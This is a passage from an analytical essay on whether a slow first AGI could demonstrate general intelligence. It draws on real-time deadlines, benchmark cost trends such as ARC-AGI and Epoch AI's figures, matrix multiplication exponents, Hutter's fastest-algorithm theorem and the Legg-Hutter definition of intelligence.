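The philosopher Jack Copeland, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, observes that parts of our brains solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball. A slow machine could solve them too and print out where its hand should have been. This would be good evidence that its method was right, but the machine would still have missed the ball. Weather forecasting, which Dennett uses as a comparison, is similar. Meteorologists can use last year's records to test a program that needs a week to predict the next day's weather. If it does well,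 it is an accurate model of the weather, but its predictions still arrive too late to be forecasts.

Buying more chips does not always solve the problem. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why, using NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip, as an example. A typical language model passes its data through about 100 layers in order, and each layer needs at least two large blocks of arithmetic, one after the other. At roughly 100 microseconds per block, a token takes at least 20 milliseconds. Extra chips can't remove this limit, because each token has to wait for the one before it. In the driver's 0.3 seconds, the model could produce at most 15 tokens. The exact figures depend on the chip and the model, but total FLOP/s alone can't show whether a machine will meet a hard deadline.

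Dennett suspected that electronic computers might never be fast enough for the full range of human activity. He was ready to bet that any robot as clever in real time as C-3PO in *Star Wars* would have an organic brain. Driverless cars show that computers can meet some strict time limits, but driving is only a small part of the activity he had in mind.

### Slowing the world to match the machine

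Dennett remarked that "slowing down the outside world" would have the same effect as speeding up the machine, if the idea made sense. It makes sense in a simulation, where a programmer can make a simulated road advance by a thousandth of a second for every second that passes in the laboratory. By Hutter's reasoning, a program with a slowdown of 1,000 will then drive just as it would if the program and the road both ran at full speed. Anyone can then play the recording back a thousand times faster and watch the car brake in time. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's chapter, mentions a similar remedy for a very fast mind, which might cope with an outside world that seems very slow partly by being virtual.

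This is a good reply to Dennett, but it has limits. A slow machine can demonstrate driving or catching in a simulated world, but the quality of the demonstration depends on how well the simulation models conditions such as wet roads, worn tires and low sun.

People are much harder to include. If a simulated pedestrian has to behave as flexibly as a real person, the programmers would need to have built an AGI before they could run the test. A real person could control the pedestrian instead, but at a slowdown of 1,000, a ten-second street crossing would take almost three hours, and nobody reacts naturally at that pace. Recordings of real people can play as slowly as the machine needs, but the people in them won't respond to anything it does. A machine that uses recordings to follow live events also falls further and further behind, because it needs almost three years to watch one day of video.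 Hutter describes a similar problem for people trying to follow a virtual society that runs far faster than they do.

Physical experiments don't slow down either. Hutter notes that discovering new physics would be difficult or impossible inside a virtual world. A simulation follows the laws its programmers gave it, so it can't reveal a law they didn't know. The machine needs a real laboratory for that, and there a one-minute chemical reaction will be over long before a slow machine can decide to turn down the heat. It could still design the experiment in advance, have technicians run it, and spend months analysing the results, because most of the thinking in research happens between experiments.

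A slow run can therefore demonstrate abilities that have no deadline, including much of mathematics, writing and analysis. For abilities that depend on timing, it can show only that the method is right and would work on a fast enough machine. Dennett conceded that if computers turned out to be too slow to act as intelligences in our world, AI researchers could still claim to have discovered the essence of mentality. He wrote that the result would be crushing only for those who had set their hearts on building a working humanoid.

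## Whether efficiency follows once something works

Premise 3 of the argument for a slow demonstration is that once something works, efficiency follows. Several slow or costly successes in AI later became fast or cheap, and chess is the best-known example.

### Chess, olympiad problems and colored grids

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It used 480 chips designed only for chess and examined about 200 million positions per second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a chess program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second. Its opponents were weaker than Kasparov, but the result corresponded to a rating of about 2,900, higher than any person had reached.

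The phone examined about 10,000 times fewer positions than Deep Blue, so faster chips can't be the main explanation. Programmers had found better ways to judge a position and to decide which moves to ignore. This partly supports McCarthy's expectation that better methods would replace brute force, although 20,000 positions per second is still far more than a person considers.

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but they took up to three days on some of them, and people had to translate the problems into a formal language first. A year later the company's Gemini Deep Think solved five of that year's six problems from the ordinary text, within the time limit.

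The fast demonstration followed the slow one within twelve months, but it was not necessarily cheaper to run. Deep Think explored many lines of reasoning at once, which saves time but not computation. Running a hundred chips for an hour costs about as much as running one chip for a hundred hours.

ARC-AGI-1 offers better evidence about cost. It is a set of puzzles in which the solver looks at a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on 100 puzzles that were not public:

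| Samples per puzzle | Score | Time per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 1.3 minutes | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 13.8 minutes | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so even the smaller run cost five times as much per puzzle as a person. ARC Prize predicted that the cost would fall dramatically over the following months and years.

When OpenAI first released o3 as a product, in April 2025, it performed worse than the preview version, which customers could not buy. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the released model was different and had less computing power available for each puzzle. It scored 41 percent at its low setting and 53 percent at its medium setting. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score.

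In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent at $0.52 per puzzle, a result that ARC Prize verified. That is about a tenth of what it costs to have a person solve one. Gemini scored higher than both o3 runs and was about 8,800 times cheaper than the larger run and 50 times cheaper than the smaller one.

The o3 prices are uncertain. OpenAI had not set a price for the model, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of related models and revised it twice. In December 2024 the software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted a figure of $6,677 for running the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's page now lists $66,772 for the same run. The run used 111 million tokens, which would cost about $8,900 at the page's stated current rate of $80 per million, so the higher figure seems to be left over from the first revision. The cost still fell a great deal, but the exact factor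 is unreliable.

Some of the fall may also come from training on this kind of puzzle. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize thought the training data for later models probably included them too. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, the released o3 scored below 3 percent.

### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the trend across many models in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the token price at the time, then tracked the models with the best scores for the money. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell about 5-fold per year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 12-fold per year on competition mathematics. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test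 of repairing software, is also about 5-fold per year, but it rests on 13 data points and its margin of error includes no fall at all.

In *The Plunging Price of Thought*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI use five benchmarks and data since 2023 to estimate that the price of reaching a given score has fallen 13-fold per year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the report, gives an example from GPQA-Diamond. A model that OpenAI released in January 2025 reached a certain score at 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall.

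In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower rate. He estimated each model's ability from its scores on many benchmarks, then calculated how the list price per token of a given level of ability changed across the whole market. The price fell by about 40 percent (1.7-fold) per year from January 2025 to July 2026. Half of the fall occurred in two months, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

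Zhu's index covers everything on sale, whereas Epoch AI assumes a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. The price of the cheapest model is the better guide to premise 3, which is about whether an efficient version will exist, not whether most people will use it. But this difference doesn't explain the whole gap between the results, because even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than the other studies report.

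Estimates of how prices change also depend on whether researchers count tokens or completed tasks. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to newer models writing many more tokens per answer. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish whether it rose or fell. He estimated a rise over a seven-month window and a fall over a 13-month window, but both margins of error include no change. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume it had been the same in every earlier month. He therefore withdrew the claim about the price per task that he had made in an earlier version.

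Electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing also became cheaper after they first worked, but at very different rates. The last column below shows how long a 1,000-fold fall in cost would take at each rate if it stayed constant.

| What became cheaper | Period | Fall per year | Time for a 1,000-fold fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 142 years | Epoch AI, via Pplware |
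| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 47 years | Epoch AI, via Pplware |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 17 years | Epoch AI, via Pplware |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 11 years | Epoch AI, via Pplware |
| AI tokens, adjusted for ability | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold | 14 years | Zhu |
| AI, fixed benchmark score | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 3 to 4 years | Gundlach and colleagues |
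| AI, fixed benchmark score | since 2023 | 13-fold | 2.7 years | Epoch AI |

Efficiency gains could therefore take anywhere from three years to more than a century. The price of running a slow AGI would presumably fall at a rate closer to those in the AI rows than to the one in the electricity row, but the AI rows cover three years at most. Even if the price fell 1,000-fold, the AGI might not run 1,000 times faster, because extra chips help only if the work can be divided among them.

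Prices also fall more slowly over time. Epoch AI found that, averaged over its five benchmarks, the price of a given score falls by 66 percent per quarter (75-fold per year) just after a model first reaches it, and by 32 percent per quarter (5-fold per year) two years later. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* repeats a possible explanation from the report, that the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra for it until competitors catch up. Part of the early fall in price would then come from lower profit rather than less computation. The report did not test this explanation.

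The newest abilities get more expensive even as old ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold per year. In their example of how both trends can hold, computation becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement in the score needs 100 times as much of it, so the record-setting run costs 10 times as much as the previous one. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending.

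The philosopher Toby Ord sees the cost of lengthy reasoning as a lasting burden, because the system incurs it with every use. Epoch AI replies that the burden may not last, since the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly. This is persuasive for abilities that models already have, but it is no reason to expect the first demonstration of a new ability to be cheap. If first demonstrations keep getting more expensive, the first AGI may be the most expensive system anyone has run.

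### Better methods, better chips and smaller models

Chips account for only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. That is a 1.8-fold gain over 18 months, compared with the 725-fold fall on GPQA-Diamond.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They began with open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition leaves sellers little room for profit. The price of reaching a given score with them fell about 4.6-fold per year. Hardware costs fell by about 30 percent per year, which explains a factor of 1.4. They credit the remaining factor of about 3 per year to better algorithms.

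They use "algorithms" broadly, however, to include better training data, distillation (training a small model on the output of a large one), and mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. So the factor of 3 covers both cleverer methods and smaller models, and their data can't separate the two.

The difference matters for premise 3. When a company replaces a large model with a small one that gets the same test score, it has found a different program rather than made the original one efficient. Zhu's data suggest that most of the progress happens this way. The list prices of individual models fell by only about 7 percent per year, and nearly all of the improvement came from new, more capable models released at similar prices.

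*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about electronic circuits, shows a similar pattern. The cost of reaching a given score fell sharply because cheaper models learned to answer more of the questions. But the cost of a fully correct answer to any one question rose, because the length of models' answers grew faster than the price of tokens fell.

Companies sometimes make an existing model cheaper to run. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent. According to Willison (2026), the company credited a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with balancing the load between machines and finding calculations that the chips could do in advance, skip or do in parallel. A slow AGI would need this sort of improvement if no smaller program could replace it. But an 80 percent cut is a factor of 5, and removing a 1,000-fold slowdown would take more than four such cuts in a row.

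A smaller replacement may also be worse at everything else, even if it matches the original on the benchmark. Zhu found that results on six of the nine benchmarks he could check looked as if some models had seen the questions during training. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of models, but it lowered his estimates of the yearly fall in price to about 30 percent. This is a serious problem for AGI, because a cheap successor would have to match the original across the whole range of intellectual tasks, and a falling price on five benchmarks doesn't show that it would.

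### A method that never scaled

Chess, the olympiad and ARC-AGI-1 are famous partly because AI systems eventually succeeded at them. The price studies have the same bias towards successes. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out that the cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only for models that can reach it. A price series therefore begins with a success and omits abilities that no system has achieved.

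Exhaustive theorem proving, the search described in Gödel's letter, is a case that ended badly. It works on short proofs. Suppose that proofs use two symbols and a computer checks a billion candidates per second:

| Length of proof | Candidates of that length | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 symbols | 1.1 × 10⁹ | about 1 second |
| 60 symbols | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 90 symbols | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 39 billion years |

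In the same time, a computer 1,000 times faster could find proofs only ten symbols longer, even though the first row could reasonably suggest that the method works and only needs a faster computer. Researchers in the 1960s developed resolution, a much more efficient method, but were also disappointed because their programs failed to prove theorems that involved more than a few dozen facts.

Computers did eventually prove hard theorems. AlphaProof also searches for formal proofs, but it uses a trained network to identify steps that look promising. Theorem proving therefore became efficient after about half a century, using a different method from exhaustive search, which never became efficient.

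Theorem proving differs from chess in how the computation required grows with the size of the problem. Deep Blue played the full game against the best player in the world, so later programmers only had to do the same job with less computation. The theorem provers had solved only small problems. A slow AGI that could hold a full conversation or do a week's work would resemble Deep Blue, and the record of falling prices would be a fair guide to its future cost. If it could manage only very short tasks, and each extra minute of work doubled the computation required, premise 3 would probably fail.

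The human brain is another reason to expect that efficient versions of human abilities are possible. ARC Prize says a person solves one of its puzzles on only cents' worth of energy. The task therefore doesn't inherently need $4,560 worth of computing, although this doesn't show that a digital chip can be as economical as a brain.

### How many copies a first AGI could have

A first demonstration would prove that AGI is possible but leave most of the practical work undone. The o3 preview could solve puzzles in December 2024, but OpenAI still had to build a version it could afford to offer to the public, and its first attempt was much weaker than the preview. Someone would also have to supply enough machines to run the first AGI for more than a few users.

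Loosemore and Goertzel thought much depended on whether the first AGI needed a supercomputer or could run on far less. They estimated that, with a massive effort, the world could build perhaps hundreds of top supercomputers within a couple of years, but probably not a million. If the first AGI needed an extremely expensive machine and its owners moved slowly, they thought doubling its intelligence might take five years. If it ran on ordinary hardware with open-source software, they suggested two months. These figures were illustrative, but the underlying point is sound. A program is easy to copy, so the number of copies depends on how many machines can run it.

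The number of copies of an AGI that a data center could run depends on how much hardware each copy needs. If an AGI needed all of Colossus 2 to think at human speed, Colossus 2 could run only one copy. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have about two and a half times that capacity by January 2028, enough for two more. If the same AGI needed only one Rubin GPU, Colossus 2 would have enough arithmetic for about 165,000 copies. Epoch AI's review of 2025 makes the single-chip case more plausible, since it reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

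Training changes the scenario Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind. In the earlier example, Colossus 2 took about ten days to train an AGI that needed 10¹⁸ FLOP per second of thought. After training, the same chips could run more than 1,000 copies at human speed, assuming 40 percent utilisation. A laboratory that had to train an AGI would therefore already own enough hardware to run many copies of it.

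This doesn't hold if the system takes little computation to train but a lot to run, as a model would if it needed 1,024 samples for every answer. The larger o3 run used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one. A site that could run 1,000 copies in the smaller setting could run only about six in the larger one.

Extra machines could also make one copy better instead of running more copies. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* explains that if doubling the hardware more than doubles the system's performance, a very large system could be good value for money before a human-sized one is. For example, it might cost as much as 1,000 workers but achieve more than they do. AI Impacts had not investigated whether performance grows this way.

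Benchmark scores suggest diminishing returns from more computation. The o3 preview scored 12 percentage points higher with 172 times as much computation. On *Razavi-Bench*, the first 95 percent of the marks cost about $8, and the next 3.5 points cost another $20. However, test scores have a maximum, and the last few points may be worth far more than the rest. An engineer who gets one circuit in twenty wrong is much less useful than one who gets nearly all of them right.

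## What a specification tells us about running time

The evidence of falling prices covers tasks that some program can already do. Engineers often need to know how much computing time a task will take before they have written the program, and for ordinary software they can usually work it out. Some people say this is impossible for AGI, because nobody has stated exactly what an AGI must do.

### From a task to a number of seconds

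To predict a running time, an engineer:

1. states exactly what the program must do
2. chooses a method
3. counts the steps the method takes on an input of a given size
4. divides by the number of steps the machine performs per second

A specification states exactly what a program must do, so anyone can judge whether an output is correct. Suppose someone wants to sort a billion numbers in ascending order on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. The specification is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, and no number may be smaller than the one before it.

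One way to do the job is selection sort. The program looks through the whole list for the smallest number, moves it to the front, then repeats this with the remaining numbers until the list is sorted. With one comparison and one step of bookkeeping for each number it looks at, this takes about n² steps for n numbers. Merge sort instead sorts the numbers into pairs, merges the pairs into sorted fours, the fours into sorted eights, and continues until one list remains. Each round passes through all the numbers once and doubles the length of the sorted pieces, so a billion numbers need only 30 rounds.

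| Method | Steps for n numbers | Steps for a billion numbers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection sort | n² | 10¹⁸ | about 32 years |
| Merge sort | n log₂ n | 3 × 10¹⁰ | about 30 seconds |

Both methods meet the same specification, but selection sort takes about 33 million times as long as the other. The specification therefore doesn't determine the running time. Selection sort would need eleven and a half days even on a machine 1,000 times faster.

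Selection sort and merge sort are algorithms, or step-by-step methods. An implementation is a program that carries out an algorithm on a particular machine, and its running time can differ from the prediction even when the step count is right. A billion numbers at eight bytes each take up 8 GB. If the machine has less memory than that and must keep fetching numbers from a disk, merge sort will take much longer than 30 seconds.

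A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, such as a hundred lists with their correct answers, so it only samples what the specification covers. If none of the hundred lists contains the same number twice, a program that drops repeated numbers can get a perfect score and still be wrong.

Image recognition has benchmarks but no specification. Nobody has written a rule that determines whether any given arrangement of pixels shows a cat. To make a benchmark, people label a collection of pictures, and researchers then count how often a program agrees with the labels. Researchers can count the operations in the network ResNet-152, but without a specification nobody can prove that it recognises pictures correctly.

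### The least a task can cost

The sorting estimate gives the running times of two known methods. Finding the shortest possible running time is much harder, because it requires a proof about every method that meets the specification, including those nobody has thought of.

Sorting is one of the few tasks with a good proof of this kind. A billion numbers can arrive in 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 10⁹ different orders, and a program that sorts by comparing pairs of numbers must be able to distinguish all of them. Each comparison has two possible results, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. Finding the right order can therefore take at least 28 billion comparisons, and merge sort needs hardly more than that. But the proof covers only programs that sort by comparing numbers. If the numbers are whole and have at most nine digits, a program can put them into ten piles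 by their last digit, gather the piles in order, and repeat this for each remaining digit from right to left. It finishes after nine passes without comparing any two numbers.

Matrix multiplication has been far more difficult, although it accounts for most of the arithmetic in today's AI models and its specification fits on one line. A square matrix is a grid of numbers with n rows and n columns. Each entry of the product is the sum of the products of paired entries from a row of the first matrix and a column of the second. Computing this directly takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in all.

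According to Quanta Magazine (2021), people thought for centuries that multiplying two n-by-n matrices required on the order of n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes at least eight multiplications, and instead found a way to do it with seven. A program can divide each large matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks as the entries of a two-by-two matrix, and use Strassen's method again to multiply the blocks. Doubling n then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, so the work grows as n to the power 2.81.

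The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. By 1990 researchers had shown that it was below 2.3755. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) recounts that more than three decades of further work changed only the third decimal place. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, Duan and colleagues, 2024) reached 2.371339, and other researchers later tuned that method to get 2.371177. The only lower bound the 2024 paper could give was 2, which follows because the answer has n² entries. It also noted that the least number of multiplications needed was unknown even for three-by-three matrices.

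In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated proofs that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Li applied the new technique to a construction that Strassen published in 1987 and immediately got 2.322, which is lower than every exponent found in the intervening decades. Earlier researchers' failure to find a faster method had therefore been poor evidence that none existed.

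The lower bound may have moved as well. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a 111-page preprint on 24 November claiming that the exponent is exactly 9/4. A Russian news article, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), explains that if matrices could be multiplied faster, programmers could use the method to check lists for repeated entries with less computation than a known minimum for that task. The Lean version of the proof covers only calculations without division, and nobody had announced an independent review when the article appeared. If the proof holds, finding the exponent will have taken mathematicians 57 years from Strassen's discovery, even though they could specify the task exactly from the start.

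The table shows what the different exponents would mean for matrices with 10,000 rows, on the machine from the sorting example, if a method with exponent *e* took exactly n^*e* steps.

| Exponent | What it represents | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ordinary method | 17 minutes |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 2.8 minutes |
| 2.371 | Best result before October 2026 | 3 seconds |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, October 2026 | 1 second |
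| 2 | Lower bound before November 2026 | 0.1 seconds |

No real program achieves the last three times. A method with exponent 2.25 takes a constant times n^2.25 steps, and the constant can be enormous. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026), which made a tiny improvement to the old record, cautions that the exponent alone doesn't give the size at which a method starts to save time. OpenAI's October proof didn't construct a method. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplied an explicit one, but a summary quoted in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that nobody has yet found a case where the new exponent makes anything faster in practice.

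### Programs that are nearly optimal and useless

We can turn an exact specification of a task into a nearly optimal program without knowing a good method for the task. The computer scientist Leonid Levin published the first version of this technique in 1973, for tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as finding two numbers that multiply to give a third. Levin search runs every possible program at once and gives each program of *l* bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the running time, so shorter programs get more. It checks whatever the programs print and stops at the first correct answer. If the best program for the task is *l* bits long, the search takes at most 2ˡ times as long as that program would take to find and check the answer.

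This multiplier makes the guarantee nearly useless. If the best program is only 100 bits long, about the length of a twelve-letter word, and finishes in a millionth of a second, the guarantee still allows Levin search to take 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to avoid multiplying the whole running time by such a factor. His program starts from a specification, which can simply be a slow program that does the task correctly. It then does three jobs at the same time:

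- With 10 percent of its time, it writes out all possible proofs, roughly from the shortest up, and looks for any that show that some program meets the specification and finishes within a stated time.
- With another 10 percent, it calculates what those time limits are for the input it has to deal with.
- With the remaining 80 percent, it runs the proven program that currently has the lowest limit, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until one of these runs finishes.

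Hutter proved that for an input *x* the total time is:

**time ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c**

Here t(x) is the proven time limit of any program for the task, even an undiscovered one. The numbers *c* and *d* depend on that program and its proof but not on the input. On large enough inputs, Hutter's program is therefore usually about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct.

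His example was matrix multiplication. In 2002 he didn't know whether a method taking about n² log n steps existed, but if it did, his program would eventually use it. (If OpenAI's lower bound is right, no such method exists.) By the same reasoning, for large enough matrices, his 2002 program, given only the ordinary n³ method, would have taken at most five times as long as the explicit method that appeared in October 2026.

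The constant *c* is 40 × 2ˡ⁺¹ multiplied by a term that grows with *l*², where *l* here is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, is much shorter than proofs about real programs, but it already makes *c* greater than 10³⁰². With a proof of that length, the matrices would need roughly 10¹³⁴ rows, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe, before multiplying them took as long as searching for the proof.

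Hutter admitted that his bounds on the constants were "tremendous". He hoped that better theorem provers could reduce them, and noted that researchers had used Levin search successfully on some learning problems despite its large factor. He also cited Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some tasks have no fastest program, because for every program there is another that is faster on large inputs. His method avoids this difficulty by considering only programs that come with proofs.

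Hutter's theorem does not currently help with AGI, which has no agreed definition. As he wrote, "For poorly specified problems, Theorem 1 does not help at all." He has also proposed an exact definition of an ideal agent, called AIXI. But even if everyone accepted a definition of AGI, his theorem would give only a time limit with constants like these, and an engineer would still need a practical algorithm before estimating how many chips to buy.

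### How much of a projection is guesswork

People who say that performance projections are guesswork without a specification may mean that nobody can derive the amount of computation AGI needs, that nobody can bound that amount, or that nobody can forecast it. The argument for each is different.

Nobody can derive the running time of AGI as an engineer derives that of sorting, because there is no agreed algorithm whose steps anyone could count. The missing specification is only part of the reason. A specification of sorting gives no step count until someone chooses an algorithm, and researchers can count ResNet-152's operations without a specification. If someone found a program that could do everything people can do, researchers could quickly count its operations too, even without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

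Setting a limit doesn't always require a specification, because an example can be enough. If something already has an ability, the resources it uses are sufficient, even if nobody has defined the ability. Nobody had a formal specification of playing chess as well as Kasparov, but Deep Blue's win against him showed that its speed was enough.

The human brain is the example for general intelligence, provided that a computer can imitate what matters in it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) uses this reasoning and treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound on the speed needed. A commenter objected that graphics chips reach such speeds only on dense matrix multiplication, which uses every number in the grid. Most of the brain's connections are inactive at any moment, so a brain-like program might run much less efficiently on the chip. This objection could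 raise the upper bound a good deal, but it doesn't show that there is no bound.

The claim does hold for lower limits. Proving that AGI needs at least a certain amount of computation requires showing that every program that counts as an AGI needs that much, and nobody can do that without saying which programs count. Even then, the proof could take decades, as matrix multiplication shows. The brain is also an example of a finished system, so it is better evidence about the computation needed to run an AGI than about the computation needed to train one.

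Researchers can forecast performance without a specification or a proof if they can measure it and it has followed a steady trend. Image recognition is the best-known case. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer was correct if the right category was among the program's five guesses. The winner's error rate was about 26 percent in 2011, 16 percent in 2012 and less than 4 percent in 2015, when ResNet-152 was part of the winning entry.

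Suppose the error rate halves each time researchers use ten times as much computation. A team whose program gets 16 percent of the pictures wrong can then predict that reaching 4 percent will take 100 times as much computation. Forecasters use measured curves of this kind, called scaling laws, for today's AI models.

Such a forecast can fail when the method changes. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that scaling laws are facts about particular designs and training methods. The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 differed by only two or three percentage points, so anyone who extended that trend would not have predicted the ten-point improvement of 2012, when a deep neural network won for the first time.

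McCarthy thought, for a similar reason, that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. He wrote that most AI researchers believed it required new fundamental ideas. His objection would apply even if AGI had an exact specification, and the history of matrix multiplication supports it. Between 1990 and the summer of 2026, the best proven exponent fell by 0.0043. At that rate, reaching 2.25 would have taken about another thousand years, but OpenAI's preprints reached it within months. The forecast was no better for having an exact specification to work from. Image recognition had no such specification, yet forecasts there were good while the method stayed the same.

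A skeptic of projections can accept all this and reply that the curves predict a benchmark score, not the ability itself. A program with a 4 percent error rate on ImageNet has that rate on photographs chosen and labelled in the same way, but it may do much worse on pictures taken in fog or from an odd angle. The released version of o3 solved about half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but hardly any of those in ARC-AGI-2, so even a perfect forecast of the first score would have been a poor guide to the second.

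How much this matters depends on how closely the benchmark resembles the work. A company that wants to sort its own photographs can label a random sample and test the program on it, and the score will be a good estimate of how the program will do on the rest. AGI has no such collection of tasks to sample from. A forecaster can choose a list of tasks and a pass mark in advance, and a forecast for that list need not be guesswork, but other people may not agree that passing would amount to AGI.

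The pass mark alone can greatly change how much computation is needed. In the illustration above, cutting the error rate from 16 percent to 4 percent takes 100 times as much computation, and cutting it from 16 percent to one error in 800 takes ten million times as much. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement could therefore disagree by a factor of 100,000 about the computing power required if one sets the pass mark at 4 percent and the other at one error in 800.

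## Attempts to define general intelligence precisely

People who disagree about how much computation AGI needs often mean different things by AGI. A definition could settle the question only if it were exact enough to assess any program and set a threshold for human-level intelligence. Most exact definitions don't set that threshold, and most definitions that do rely heavily on human judgment.

### The imitation game

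Turing avoided defining intelligence and proposed his imitation game instead. The game sets a human standard, but the result depends on who asks the questions and for how long. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, report that judges have mistaken clearly unintelligent programs for people. At least one person has also failed, because a judge thought that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

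McCarthy called the Turing test one-sided because a machine could fail it and still be intelligent, if it didn't know enough about people to imitate one. Legg and Hutter add that a machine has to hide its skill at arithmetic and fake typing errors to pass. The minimum computation needed to pass would therefore include computation for imitating a human, which an AGI might not need.

Turing guessed that playing the game would take 10⁹ bits of storage. He based this on estimates of the brain's storage rather than on the test itself, so a stricter judge or a longer conversation would not have changed it. The estimates ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favored the low end and supposed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small part of that storage. He put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits for comparison. On speed, he remarked only that parts of the machines of 1950 already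 worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which left a margin of safety.

Matt Mahoney proposed a test that needs no judges, in which a program compresses a large body of text. The better the program predicts what comes next, the fewer bits it needs to store the text. In 2007 Legg and Hutter put the best programs at about 1.5 bits per character and people at about 1, so the test gives an exact score that can be compared with human performance. But they doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general AI. They also pointed out that a young child knows a great deal about dealing with the world, but little of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

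### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, wanted a measure that would apply to any machine or animal. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to one idea, the general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is:

**Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**

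- **π** is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions.
- **μ** is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
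- **Υ(π)**, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head wins half the time. A more intelligent agent would keep count and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased. Legg and Hutter thought that almost any game, problem or test could be described this way.

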